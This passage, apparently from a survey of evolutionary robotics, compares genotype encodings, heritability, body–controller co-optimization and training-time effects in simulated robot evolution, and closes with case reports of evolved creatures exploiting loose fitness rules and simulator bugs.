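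The CPPN searches produced the longest paths, but longer paths did not mean more progress. Of their 546 maxima, 188 were robots too slow to finish the test, and some searches moved from one poor robot to another without any notable gain. Thomson and colleagues conclude that the L-system landscape is the easiest to traverse and that the CPPN landscape has many poor maxima that are hard to leave. Yet the best robot in the whole experiment came from a CPPN, so the encoding's poor typical result reflected a bias toward poor robots rather than an inability to express excellent ones.

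These maps cover very little of each landscape. Under each encoding, the 30 searches formed 30 separate chains, so no two searches ever reached the same maximum. The comparison also changes more than the encoding. The mutation rate for the body was 0.16 under the direct encoding, 0.04 under the L-system and 0.02 under the CPPN, values that an earlier study had tuned for an algorithm with crossover. Under the CPPN, one network determines both the body and the sine waves, so a mutation can disturb both at once, whereas the other two encodings mutate the controllers separately. The network also received a module's depth in the tree, its parent's type and its angle of attachment instead of its coordinates in space, so it may have had less chance to produce the symmetrical bodies CPPNs are known for. Thomson and colleagues limit their conclusion to robots built as trees of modules.

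### How closely offspring resemble their parents

Selection can improve a trait only if the offspring of good parents tend to be good as well. Animal breeders measure this tendency as heritability. *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution* (De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to modular robots by plotting each offspring's trait against the average of its parents and fitting a straight line. The slope estimates the heritability, h². A slope of 1 means that a difference between two pairs of parents reappears in full among their offspring, and a slope of 0 means that none of it does.

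The measure gives a forecast of how fast a trait will respond to selection:

R = h²S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average and R is the expected gain in the next generation.

De Carlo and colleagues evolved robots for speed on flat ground with a tree encoding, which is direct, and with an L-system. These are the heritabilities in the first generation:

| Trait | Tree | L-system |
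|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Proportion (length to width) | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Number of modules | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |

If the chosen parents are 2 cm per second faster than average, the formula predicts a gain of 1.48 cm per second under the tree encoding and 0.70 under the L-system. In the experiment, the L-system's random starting population contained more fast robots, but the tree populations improved more quickly over the first ten generations, as predicted, because fast parents passed on more of their speed.

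Both encodings had the same fitness function, population size (100) and selection rule, but only the tree populations kept a range of bodies to the end. By about generation 20, the L-system populations had lost most of their variety in everything except speed, and they converged on a single body shape. De Carlo and colleagues infer that the L-system search had trouble escaping a few local maxima it found early.

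This appears to conflict with Thomson and colleagues' finding that the L-system was the easiest encoding to explore. However, the two L-systems have little in common besides the name. One attaches circles and rectangles to a flat figure, while the other produces a string of building commands for a three-dimensional robot, including commands that move the point of attachment. Unlike Thomson and colleagues, De Carlo and colleagues also used crossover, which can combine incompatible rules from two parents. An encoding's name is therefore a poor guide to how a search will behave.

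The encodings in De Carlo's comparison also differed in how they specified the controllers. The tree stored the movement of each joint directly and left the joints' controllers unconnected. The L-system described only the body and the layout of the controller, and a CPPN supplied the strengths of the connections. Part of the difference in the heritability of speed may therefore come from the controllers. This explanation works less well for the number of modules, which does not depend on the controller.

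### Traits that follow the encoding

A related property is locality, which is high if small changes to the genotype cause small changes to the robot. In the invented CPPN above, locality was poor near some values, since changing one number could remove both legs. When locality is low, good parents often have bad offspring, and the search may get stuck because almost every change to a good robot lowers its fitness.

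In *Constrained by Design* (2021), Karine Miras compared two encodings, a CPPN and an L-system, and measured the robots' speed and other traits, including size, symmetry, the number and length of limbs, the proportion of joints and the rhythm of the controller. Both encodings used the same types of module. The CPPN's robots had to fit a nine-by-nine grid, so she set the L-system's limit at 81 modules to allow its robots to grow as large.

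Each of the 20 runs per encoding began with about 50 generations of selection for new body shapes, followed by 100 generations of selection for speed. The first phase let the populations explore different bodies before speed mattered, which made the final bodies less likely to reflect an unlucky random start. The two encodings still led to very different robots.

Miras also tried to weaken the bias without replacing the encoding. For every birth, the program generated 50 candidate offspring and kept the one whose body was most like its parent's without being identical. This made the steps through the landscape smaller. She presents it as a way to evade unwanted biases, which fits the view that the bias comes partly from how mutation moves through an encoding and not only from what the encoding can express. Her main comparison, like the others, does not fully separate these two sources, because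 the L-system reproduced with crossover and the CPPN by mutation alone.

### Similar scores, different populations

In the preprint *The Cost of Becoming*, Saad Saoud (2026) matched the conditions more strictly and evolved controllers for one simulated walking body. In every condition the genotype has 34 numbers and the finished controller has 34 settings. A direct encoding copies the numbers into the settings. A static generative encoding transforms them in one pass. A developmental encoding uses them as the starting state of a process in which neighbouring cells influence one another over many steps, and the final state supplies the settings.

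The fitness function was the same throughout:

F = 1.00D − 0.28E − 0.83I + 0.79R,

where D is the distance covered, E the energy used, I the instability and R the recovery from disturbances. So were the mutation and crossover rules and the number of tests, 5,760 per run. There were 30 runs per encoding, and each run used the same starting genotypes under all three encodings, so the runs can be compared in pairs.

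| Median over 30 runs | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best final fitness | 1.610 | 1.475 |
| Diversity of the final population | 2.034 | 3.079 |
| Share of mutants with fitness above zero | 0.906 | 0.648 |
| Correlation between genetic and controller distance | 0.574 | 0.394 |
| Offspring's fitness after crossover, relative to the parents' average | −0.161 | −0.766 |

The difference in final fitness was not statistically reliable (p = 0.213), while the differences in the other rows were. Populations with the developmental encoding were more varied, but mutation and crossover ruined more of their offspring. The static generative encoding had the lowest median fitness, 1.270.

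The 95% interval for the paired difference runs from −0.342 to 0.176, so the developmental encoding might be clearly worse or slightly better, and the p-value of 0.213 does not show that the two encodings perform equally well. The data do support the claim that one fitness function can lead to comparable scores and very different populations. This claim needs some care because Saad Saoud measured diversity in the controllers' settings, and two controllers with different settings can produce much the same walk. An encoding that merely spreads its outputs more widely would also raise the measured diversity.

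The study used one simulated body, one fitness function and one kind of developmental process, and only the controller evolved. Saad Saoud presents the results as properties of this class of benchmark, not as general laws of development. The developmental encoding needs about 3,000 extra arithmetic operations to build each controller, so equal numbers of tests did not mean equal computing time.

Two of the five conditions in Tarapore and Mouret's study help show how much an encoding matters by itself. Both used the same controller for a six-legged robot, a set of coupled oscillators with 23 adjustable numbers and a fixed frequency of one cycle per second. The genotype listed the 23 numbers in one condition, and a CPPN generated them in the other. After 8,000 generations, the robots walked a median of 1.92 m in five seconds with the listed numbers and 1.79 m with the CPPN. A typical mutation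 reduced that distance by 11.9% with the listed numbers and 12.7% with the CPPN, and it changed the gaits by similar amounts in both conditions.

The large differences appeared only when the controller changed too. CPPN-encoded neural networks reached 2.93 m, but a typical mutation reduced their distance by 78.9%. These networks could also swing the legs faster than once per second, which the oscillators could not. If Tarapore and Mouret had compared only the direct encoding with the networks, the whole gap might have looked like an effect of the encoding. Their result applies to 23 numbers and a fixed body, but the encoding may matter more when it also has to build the body.

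### Robots that spin towards the light

Around 2000, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small physical robots that had to find a light. Each robot had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors, and evolution set the strengths of the connections from the sensors to the wheels. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes this first use of embodied evolution, in which eight robots bred among themselves on an electrified floor that powered them.

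Watson and Ficici already knew a good solution. In his book *Vehicles*, Valentino Braitenberg had described a robot whose left sensor drives the right wheel and whose right sensor drives the left wheel. When the light is on the left, the right wheel speeds up and the robot turns left, towards the light. Lehman and colleagues report in their collection of surprises that Watson and Ficici initially wanted to see whether evolution would find this design.

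The evolved robots did reach the light, but often in other ways. Some backed into it. Others spun in off-centre loops that drifted towards it. A robot that moves like this does not need to aim. It always turns in the same direction, and the light only changes how tightly it turns.

Watson and Ficici analysed the possible genotypes and found that spinning takes up an extremely large part of the genetic space, while Braitenberg's solution takes up a tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between turning slightly one way and slightly the other. They also found that spinning was more robust. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the steering robot could not correct its course quickly enough, was less affected by small differences between robots, and was less likely to get stuck in corners.

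A simplified model shows how these facts are connected. Let the robot's rate of turning be

w = c + (L − R),

where L and R are the readings of the left and right sensors, their difference lies between −1 and 1, and c is a constant that evolution can set anywhere from −10 to 10. To steer as Braitenberg's robot does, w has to change sign when the light moves from one side to the other. That is possible only if c lies between −1 and 1, which is a tenth of its range. With any other value the robot always turns the same way. Some of those robots will miss the light, but any successful spinner has far more room.

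Now suppose that one motor is slightly weak, which adds 1.5 to c. A robot that steered perfectly with c = 0 can no longer turn both ways, but a spinner with c = 6 still spins at c = 7.5. In this model, spinning is both common and tolerant of faulty hardware because it doesn't depend on an exact value of c. The abundance of spinning genotypes and part of their robustness therefore can't be counted as two independent causes.

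Abundance and robustness act at different moments. Abundance explains why spinning would appear early, as the theory of biased variation predicts, and why mutation would seldom destroy it. Robustness raises the score, because a robot that gets stuck in a corner reaches the light less often. Robustness probably mattered more here than in a simulation with eight identical robots, because genes passed from robot to robot and had to work on slightly different machines. Watson and colleagues also report that the evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one. If the spinners were among those controllers, abundance cannot be the whole explanation, because selection would have favoured spinning even if both solutions had been equally easy to find.

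An experimenter could separate the two explanations by starting the whole population with Braitenberg's solution. If spinners appeared and took over, their score would explain the takeover, although mutation would still have had to produce them. A second test could use identical simulated robots at low speed in an arena without corners, where spinning loses most of its known advantages. If spinning still evolved in most runs, its abundance would be the more likely reason. Lehman and colleagues mention no such test and give no figure for the size of the spinning region or the share of runs that ended in spinning.

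## A complete map of small robot bodies, and the effect of training time

Mertan and Cheney used their complete map of one small design space to check how often a search that evolves body and controller together overlooks good bodies. Song, Yang and colleagues later asked how long a controller must train before its score ranks bodies correctly.

### Controllers that fit only one body

Suppose a four-legged robot walks well because its controller swings each leg with the right force. A mutation then makes the legs longer. Longer legs would allow longer strides, but the old force hardly moves them, so the robot stumbles and scores less than its parent. A program that compares the scores immediately will discard the longer-legged robot.

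Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) use this thought experiment in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* to explain why populations so often settle early on one body. Body and controller become so closely matched that changing either one ruins the performance of both, a problem known as fragile co-adaptation. The same four researchers had argued in 2016 that this problem holds back the evolution of bodies more than the evolution of controllers.

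Their remedy, morphological innovation protection, gives a new body time to acquire a suitable controller. The program records how many generations have passed since each robot's body last changed. One robot can eliminate another only if it scores higher and its body changed at least as recently. A long-legged offspring whose body is three generations old therefore survives alongside a higher-scoring parent whose body is 400 generations old. If mutations to the offspring's controller later raise its score above the parent's, it eliminates the parent.

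Cheney and colleagues tested this on simulated soft robots that fit into a cube of 125 cells, with 30 runs of 5,000 generations per condition. Robots evolved with protection travelled 32.0 cell lengths on average, and those evolved without it travelled 21.7. Without protection, fitness hardly rose after generation 1,000, and the general shape of the best robots, usually a cube without limbs, tended not to change after generation 50. New bodies that began worse than their parents later overtook them about 77 times per run with protection, compared with 1.4 times without it.

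Protection also keeps the population more diverse, which might have helped by itself. To check this, the researchers protected new controllers instead of new bodies. These robots travelled 22.0 cell lengths, not significantly farther than robots evolved without protection. The benefit therefore depended on giving controllers time to adapt to new bodies.

### Scoring every body

The robots that Mertan and Cheney mapped are simulated in two dimensions and fit into a three-by-three grid of cells. Each cell can be empty, soft, rigid, or a muscle that stretches either horizontally or vertically. Of the 1,953,125 ways to fill the grid, 1,305,840 count as viable bodies, which need at least three muscles. The task is to reach a target across flat ground. The fitness function rewards progress towards the target and subtracts a little for every time step before the robot arrives.

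Each controller is a small neural network with 1,417 adjustable numbers. For every body, the program evolved a population of 20 controllers for 300 generations and recorded the best score. This took about 6,000 simulations per body and nearly eight billion for the whole map. Mertan and Cheney call this best score the body's estimated true fitness and treat it as a lower bound.

A large group of bodies scored below −4.4, meaning they hardly moved. The scores of the rest were centred on about −3, with a few bodies scoring far higher. Neither the number of muscles nor their share of the body predicted the score well, because much depended on where the muscles were. On average, a body was 1.9 single-cell changes away from the nearest local maximum but 7.1 away from the best body on the map.

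### Three ways of choosing survivors

Mertan and Cheney then let bodies and controllers evolve together in the same space, using three algorithms with 100 runs of 10,000 generations each. In all three, every parent produces one offspring per generation. Half the mutations change one cell of the body and the other half the controller. The algorithms differ in which robots survive.

Age-fitness Pareto optimization (AFPO) counts a robot's age from the random ancestor that founded its lineage. A robot can eliminate another only if it has a higher score and a lower age. One random newcomer joins the population of 20 each generation, and the age rule protects it from lineages that have had longer to improve. The rule doesn't protect an offspring with a changed body from its relatives, because their ages are counted from the same ancestor. Morphological innovation protection works much the same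 way, except that it resets the age to zero whenever the body changes.

MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps a collection of different kinds of robots and looks for the best of each kind:

1. The experimenter chooses a few features that define the kinds. Mertan and Cheney used the number of muscles and the number of passive (soft or rigid) cells. With at least three muscles and at most nine cells in total, there are 28 combinations, called niches.
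2. The program mutates robots from the collection and tests the offspring.
3. It works out which niche each offspring belongs to. If the niche is empty, the offspring moves in. If not, it replaces the occupant only by scoring higher.
4. The occupants of all the niches serve as parents for the next round.

In MAP-Elites, a robot with four muscles and two passive cells never competes with one that has nine muscles, so a mediocre kind of robot can survive and become the ancestor of something better. Unlike novelty search, which also preserves unusual designs, MAP-Elites uses the objective to choose between robots in the same niche.

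### What the searches missed

Mertan and Cheney call a body near-optimal if its score lies in the top 30% of the range between the worst score, −5.27, and the best, 5.87. That puts the threshold at 2.53, which 308 bodies, or about one in 4,240, reach.

| Out of 100 runs | AFPO | MAP-Elites | Innovation protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended with a near-optimal robot | 17 | 22 | 13 |
| Ended on a local maximum among bodies | 22 | 62 | 43 |
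| Ended on a body with a better neighbour | 78 | 38 | 57 |

All three algorithms missed the near-optimal bodies in most runs. The final scores under AFPO and MAP-Elites were statistically indistinguishable, so MAP-Elites gained no measurable advantage from maintaining 28 kinds of robot. Innovation protection did slightly worse overall, but one of its runs produced the best robot.

The runs in the last row of the table are more surprising, because the search stopped improving even though changing a single cell would have given the robot a body with a higher estimated score. The only obstacle was that the existing controller did not suit the better body. The combination of body and controller was probably at a local maximum.

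Finding a good body by chance was probably not the main difficulty. A run with a population of 20 creates about 100,000 offspring with changed bodies. If those were random draws from the map, about 24 would be near-optimal. The real number could be much lower because mutants resemble their parents, but a run still has many chances to produce a good body, which must then score well enough to be selected.

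During the 10,000 generations of co-optimization, the searches found better controllers for 94,201 bodies than the original 300 generations of training had, and Mertan and Cheney raised those bodies' scores on the map. The best original score was 2.35, below the threshold of 2.53, so all 308 near-optimal bodies seem to owe their status to these longer runs. Other bodies may have just as much potential but never received as much training. The map is therefore better for showing that most runs fell short than for identifying the best bodies. The number of runs that ended on local maxima may also be too high, since some neighbouring bodies may be better than their recorded scores.

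Innovation protection raised the distance travelled by almost half in the 2017 experiments, but it did poorly here. Mertan and Cheney point out that their version protects every change of body, whereas the original could use a threshold. For robots of up to 1,000 cells, Cheney and colleagues got the best results by protecting only changes to more than 20% of the cells. But protection worked well without a threshold for their 125-cell robots. The baseline may matter more, since the 2017 experiments compared innovation protection with a program that had no protection, while here it was compared with AFPO, which already protects its random newcomers.

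### Why the search discards good bodies

To find out what went wrong, Mertan and Cheney compared the change in score that the program measured when an offspring with a changed body inherited its parent's controller with the difference between the parent's and offspring's body scores on the map. On average, the measured drop was much larger than the drop on the map under all three algorithms.

Suppose a parent scores 1.0 and its offspring has a body that could score 1.8 with a suitable controller but scores only 0.2 with the inherited one. The program records a loss of 0.8, even though the map shows a gain of the same size. Under MAP-Elites, replacing a horizontal muscle with a vertical one leaves the robot in the same niche, so the offspring is discarded unless it immediately outscores the occupant. That may be why the undervaluation was worst under MAP-Elites.

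Mertan and Cheney also checked which robots in the runs would have survived if the algorithms had used the scores on the map. All three algorithms regularly eliminated offspring with more potential than the robots they kept.

Selection is unreliable at the start of a run for another reason. Among the best 1% of bodies, scores early in controller training had almost no correlation with the final ranking, so an early choice between two good bodies is nearly random. The winner's controller then keeps improving, and a better body that appears later has to compete with it. Mertan and Cheney hypothesize that this works like the first-mover advantage of a company whose customers find it costly to switch to a better product.

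A control experiment supports the diagnosis. Mertan and Cheney ran AFPO 100 more times, evolving only the bodies and taking each body's score from the map. These searches consistently found near-optimal bodies and did significantly better than all three forms of co-optimization, with half the population and a tenth of the generations. Good bodies are therefore fairly easy for evolution to find when the scores are accurate.

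The experiment saves computation only because the map already existed. Looking up the scores of 10,000 bodies takes no simulation, but producing those scores takes 6,000 simulations per body, or 60 million if all the bodies are different, compared with about 200,000 for a co-optimization run. The experiment identifies the cause of the failure but does not provide a method that needs less computation, and Mertan and Cheney acknowledge that true scores are unavailable in practice.

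The result holds beyond this grid. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* describes experiments in two spaces of bodies and two environments, where co-optimization also missed regions of good bodies that a search over bodies alone found easily. In all these cases, the fitness function and the available bodies stayed the same, so fragile co-adaptation makes evolution less likely to find good bodies but does not rule them out.

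### Attempts to make controllers transferable

The most direct solution is to train a new controller from scratch for every body, as Gupta and colleagues did with their simulated animals. This takes a lot of computation, and *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) still describes the failure of controllers when the body changes as a recurring challenge.

Another approach is to train one controller for many bodies. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025) clusters similar bodies and trains a shared controller for each cluster. On flat ground, in the design space Gupta and colleagues used, this produced robots that moved like quadrupeds, crabs, bipeds and spinners, a far greater variety than earlier methods had found.

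Sharing a controller can also introduce a bias. In *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025), a single controller operated every body in the population, and the bodies became too similar, a problem the paper calls diversity collapse. This may be because bodies the controller already handled well had an advantage over unfamiliar ones. Training the controller further on each new generation of bodies solved the problem.

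### When a changing body helps the controller

Separating the two searches has a drawback. Mertan and Cheney took the five highest-scoring bodies on their map, whose best controllers had all come from runs with innovation protection. They kept each body fixed and evolved controllers for it from scratch, in ten runs of 10,000 generations. Because co-optimization uses half its tests on changes to the body, they halved the population so that both methods put equal effort into controllers.

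For two of the five bodies, Mertan and Cheney estimated that a fixed-body run had less than a 1% chance of matching the score from co-optimization. The fixed-body runs got stuck at local maxima, with controllers that no small change could improve. The ancestors of the co-optimized robots had passed through a series of different bodies, and a small change that doesn't improve a controller in one body may improve it in the next. Mertan and Cheney suggest that repeatedly changing the problem in this way, known as goal-switching, led to better controllers. Pagliuca and Nolfi's walkers had shown a similar advantage for co-evolution.

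Mertan and Cheney acknowledge that the comparison favours co-optimization in one respect. They took the best results from 300 co-optimization runs, each with twice the computing resources, and compared them with ten fixed-body runs per body. The 1% figure also relies on a statistical distribution fitted to only ten results. For the other three bodies, training the controller alone could plausibly do as well as co-optimization. The finding shows that a fixed body can make a good controller harder to evolve, but not how often it does.

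All of these results come from one task on flat ground, with two-dimensional robots and one type of neural network. The robots have at most nine cells, so changing one cell alters the body a lot. Mertan and Cheney expect larger robots to have places where a small change is just as disruptive. They may be right, but Pagliuca and Nolfi's bodies changed by small amounts and kept evolving throughout the run.

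### How training time changes the ranking

Even when every body gets its own new controller, the experimenter has to decide when to stop training. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* that this decision strongly affects which bodies evolve. They distinguish a body's true potential, which is the score it reaches once training has levelled off, from its morphological intelligence, which is the speed at which training approaches that level.

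The controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly tries out a controller and adjusts it towards actions that earned more reward. One round of trials and adjustments is an iteration. Apart from random noise, Song and colleagues describe the score of a body after C iterations as

f(C) = A tanh(αC / C*).

Here A is the true potential, α is the learning speed and C* is the number of iterations needed for training to level off, set at 3,000. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and flattens as it approaches 1, so the score rises towards A. The program estimates A and α for each body by fitting this curve to its training record.

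In an invented example, a quick body has A = 10 and α = 3, and a slow one has A = 14 and α = 1.5. After 1,000 iterations, the quick body scores 10 × tanh(1), or 7.6, and the slow one scores 14 × tanh(0.5), or 6.5.

| Iterations | Quick body | Slow body |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 500 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| 3,000 | 10.0 | 12.7 |

The slow body takes the lead after about 1,570 iterations. If training stops at 1,000, which Song and colleagues describe as a common setting, selection favours the quick body and may eliminate the slow one before its potential shows. When x is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so early in training the score is approximately AαC/C*. Very short training therefore ranks bodies by potential times learning speed (30 for the quick body and 21 for the slow one), while very long training ranks them by potential alone.

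Stopping training early would do little harm if the bodies that learn fastest also had the highest potential. Song and colleagues tested this with soft robots that had to carry a box. Among 250 high-performing bodies, the rank correlation between learning speed and true potential was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. But these bodies were the top 5% of all those tested, and choosing only high scorers can hide a relation that exists among bodies in general. The result also comes from a single task. The figure still matters for the later stages of a search, when the choice is among good bodies.

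### Evolution under different training budgets

In their main experiments, Song and colleagues evolved soft robots on a five-by-five grid for three tasks: carrying a box, pushing a box and crossing a soft bridge. They stopped training after 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 iterations. They did five runs per condition and tested 1,000 bodies in each run. Afterwards, they retrained the bodies from the shorter conditions for 3,000 iterations to compare all bodies on equal terms.

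Box-carrying robots trained for 1,000 iterations or fewer performed significantly below their potential, but at 2,000 iterations the shortfall was no longer significant. The robots that survived selection after short training also ranked lower in true potential. With short training, the average learning speed of survivors rose over the generations, most clearly at 200 iterations, but at 3,000 iterations it stayed roughly level. Longer training generally produced better final robots and more variety among the good ones.

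Training time during evolution had a modest effect on learning speed compared with the differences between individual bodies. In the box-carrying task, bodies evolved with 500 training iterations needed an average of 1,995 iterations to come within 5% of their peak score (standard deviation about 800), and those evolved with 3,000 needed 2,201 (standard deviation about 670). Bodies evolved with 200 iterations, the shortest training, needed 2,086, so they were not the quickest learners by this measure.

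Even 3,000 iterations may be too few for some bodies. Song and colleagues chose this limit based on how soon each training curve came within 5% of its peak, but the peak is the highest score within those 3,000 iterations. The slow body in the example would therefore count as converged after about 2,590 iterations, although its score is still rising from 12 towards 14.

An earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues found a similar effect. They compared robots that used their inherited controllers unchanged with robots whose controllers also went through a learning phase, and kept everything else the same. Learning made the robots three to four times faster and changed the bodies that evolved. The number of limbs increased over the generations with learning and decreased without it, and the robots with learning also tended to be more symmetrical.

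### The morphological Baldwin effect

More than a century ago, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that behaviour animals first have to learn can become innate over many generations. Learning takes time and energy, so individuals born with less to learn have an advantage. The Baldwin effect differs from Lamarckian inheritance in that parents do not pass learned skills directly to their offspring.

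As background to their soft robots, Kriegman and colleagues describe a simple computer demonstration from the 1980s by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, using a problem on which evolution alone did no better than random search. When Hinton and Nowlan let part of each genotype's string vary at random during life, individuals that were nearly right could find the solution by chance, so selection could favour them over individuals that were far from it. Kriegman's robots went through a similar process, in which rolling first evolved as a behaviour late in life and eventually began at birth.

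Gupta and colleagues reported a version of the effect in which evolution changes the body, and each new body's controller learns from scratch. They measured how much training a body needed to reach the score that marked the top quarter of the starting population. Within ten generations, the average training time fell by half. In one lineage, the eighth-generation body reached its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time, and its own final score was twice as high.

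Fitness in this experiment depended only on performance at the end of training. Gupta and colleagues explain the gain in learning speed by energy efficiency. Energy-efficient bodies both learn faster and perform better at the end, so selection for final performance also increases learning speed.

Song and colleagues conclude instead that the morphological Baldwin effect is an artifact of stopping training too early, not a general tendency of evolution. They observe that the training curves published by Gupta and colleagues were still rising when training stopped. When training stops that early, the final score already depends on learning speed, as it does for the two invented bodies at 1,000 iterations. In Song and colleagues' own experiments, learning speed rose over the generations when training was short and stayed level when it was long.

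This seriously challenges the general claim, but it doesn't settle what happened in the original experiment. Song and colleagues used two-dimensional soft robots and did not repeat Gupta's experiment with longer training. The two groups also measured learning speed differently. Gupta and colleagues counted the training needed to reach a fixed score, while Song and colleagues measured how quickly a body approached its own maximum.

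The difference matters because a body with more potential reaches a fixed score sooner even if α is the same. Suppose two bodies have α = 1.5, but one has A = 10 and the other A = 14. By the formula, the body with A = 10 needs about 1,730 iterations to score 7, and the body with A = 14 needs about 1,100. Selecting only for true potential would therefore shorten training time on Gupta's measure and leave Song's measure unchanged. The effect Gupta and colleagues measured could persist with unlimited training, but it would then partly reflect better bodies rather than bodies that are easier to train.

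*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* uses another measure, the learning delta, a robot's score after training minus its score before. The delta grew over the generations. It also grew, though less steeply, in a control experiment where each offspring had a random body and inherited only the controller. Part of the increase must therefore have come from something other than better bodies, most likely the inherited controllers. Inheritance cannot explain the result of Gupta and colleagues, because their controllers inherited nothing, but the control experiment shows that faster or greater learning need not come from the body.

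Song and colleagues' paper appeared in August 2026, and Gupta and colleagues do not seem to have replied. Repeating the original experiment with training continued until the curves level off, and reporting both measures, would help considerably to resolve the dispute.

### Training only as long as necessary

Training every controller for 3,000 iterations reduces the bias but wastes effort on bodies that are clearly poor. Song and colleagues therefore propose AdaControl, which adjusts the amount of training in each generation:

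1. The program trains every robot's controller for 500 iterations.
2. It ranks the robots and provisionally picks the survivors.
3. It estimates α for every robot from its training curve so far, and divides the survivors' average by the average of the whole population. The result is r.
4. If r is above 1.1, quick learners are probably over-represented. The program trains all the controllers for another 100 iterations and returns to step 2.
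5. Once r falls to 1.1 or below, or training reaches 2,000 iterations, the program breeds from the survivors.

With just the two invented bodies from the table, the average α is 2.25. While the quick body leads, r is 3/2.25, or 1.33, and training continues. At the check after 1,600 iterations, the slow body leads, so r drops to 0.67 and the program selects the slow body.

AdaControl needed an average of 1,064 training iterations per body for carrying a box, 610 for pushing one and 584 for crossing the bridge. That is 65% to 81% fewer than 3,000, and the best robots it found were about as good as those trained for 3,000 iterations. In the two box tasks, it produced a greater variety of good bodies. It also matched two methods that use large generative models to propose new bodies. A scheme that set the training time for each robot separately used more iterations and performed worse overall.

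Some of these advantages depend on tuning. Song and colleagues tried six thresholds for r and chose 1.1 mainly because it gave the most variety in two of the three tasks, the same tasks on which they then reported AdaControl's variety. The savings do not account for the computation used to test the thresholds. Stricter thresholds used more computation but often reduced variety. They suggest that very accurate scores make selection so predictable that the population narrows sooner. If so, leaving some error in the scores should produce a wider range of bodies than removing all of it.

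The method also assumes that over-representation of quick learners is a sign of error. When quick learners really do have more potential, r correctly stays high, and the program trains up to the limit without changing its choice. Early estimates of α are also uncertain, because the first part of the curve is almost a straight line whose slope depends on both A and α. AdaControl has so far worked in three simulated tasks with soft robots. It controls only training time, but the size of the neural network and the learning algorithm could favour some bodies in the same way.

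## Case reports of high fitness and unintended behaviour

In the experiments on training time, some good bodies scored too low because their controllers had not finished learning. The opposite error occurs when a design scores very well while doing something the experimenter did not want. Researchers usually find such designs by accident, fix the program and publish only the experiment that worked, so for years most of the stories spread by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues included 27 of them in their 2018 preprint and 32 in the version they published in 2020.

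"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" groups its accounts by the kind of surprise, such as a misspecified fitness function or a hidden software bug. To judge how much the fitness function determines, it is more useful to ask whether the high score came from the scoring rule, the simulated world, or the way the program ran the test.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with their bodies and neural controllers evolving together. The video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successful ones swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a cube, and a second video contains outtakes.

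Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims first tried to evolve movement on land, he defined a creature's fitness as its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over. Some added a somersault, which kept them moving for longer.

Falling scored well because a tall body moves a long way as it topples. If a thin upright pole topples without slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the pole's height. A ten-metre pole therefore covers five metres, which averages 0.5 m per second over a ten-second test. A pole twice as tall averages twice that speed, and neither needs muscles or a controller. In a 100-second test, the ten-metre pole would average only 0.05 m per second, and a slow walker could beat it. The scoring rule was a poor measure of walking partly because the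 test was so short.

Sims let each body settle under gravity before the program began to reward movement, so that tall creatures gained nothing by falling over. In the later contests over a cube, he also made taller creatures start farther back, because they could otherwise win by falling onto it.

Peter Krcah, who worked with a different simulator, bred creatures to jump. His first rule scored the greatest height that the centre of gravity reached during the test:

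F₁ = max z_c(t),

where z_c(t) is the height of the centre of gravity at time t. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a motionless tower, whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

To close this loophole, Krcah scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been closest to the ground at the start:

F₂ = max z_k(t),

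where k is that block. A motionless tower gains nothing under this rule. But some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, so that its foot swung high into the air. A 70 cm pole could raise its foot by nearly 70 cm in this way without jumping at all.

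Lehman and colleagues do not mention a third rule. One possibility would be to score the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment:

F₃ = max over t of (min over i of zᵢ(t)).

Both the tower and the upended pole would score close to zero, because some part of each is always near the ground. This measure is closer to what people mean by jumping, although it might also have loopholes.

Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often simpler for evolution than achieving the intended result. This fits the theory of biased variation, since a tower needs only longer blocks, whereas a jumper needs a body that can push off and a controller that pushes at the right moment. But Krcah's towers appeared only occasionally, even though a tall enough tower scored higher than any small jumper under the first rule.

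### Flaws in the simulated world

Sims also found creatures that jumped by exploiting a bug. If two of a creature's corners struck each other in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. The fault was in the simulated physics, and even F₃ would have rightly given such a creature a high score, since it did leave the simulated ground.

His swimmers, which he selected for speed, gained energy from the way the simulator calculated movement. A simulator advances in small time steps, and Sims at first used the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. The resulting errors are small for slow movements but can accumulate for fast ones. In a simple model, a body part swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency ω. The energy of an ideal spring never changes, but each Euler step of length h multiplies it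 by

1 + h²ω².

With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a body part that swings once every two seconds gains about 10% in energy per second, while one that swings five times a second multiplies its energy by about 12,000 in the same time. Drag in the simulated water would absorb some of this energy, but rapid twitching would still gain far more than slow paddling. Some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

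The system that Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimates its error and adjusts the time step. Once he fixed the bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

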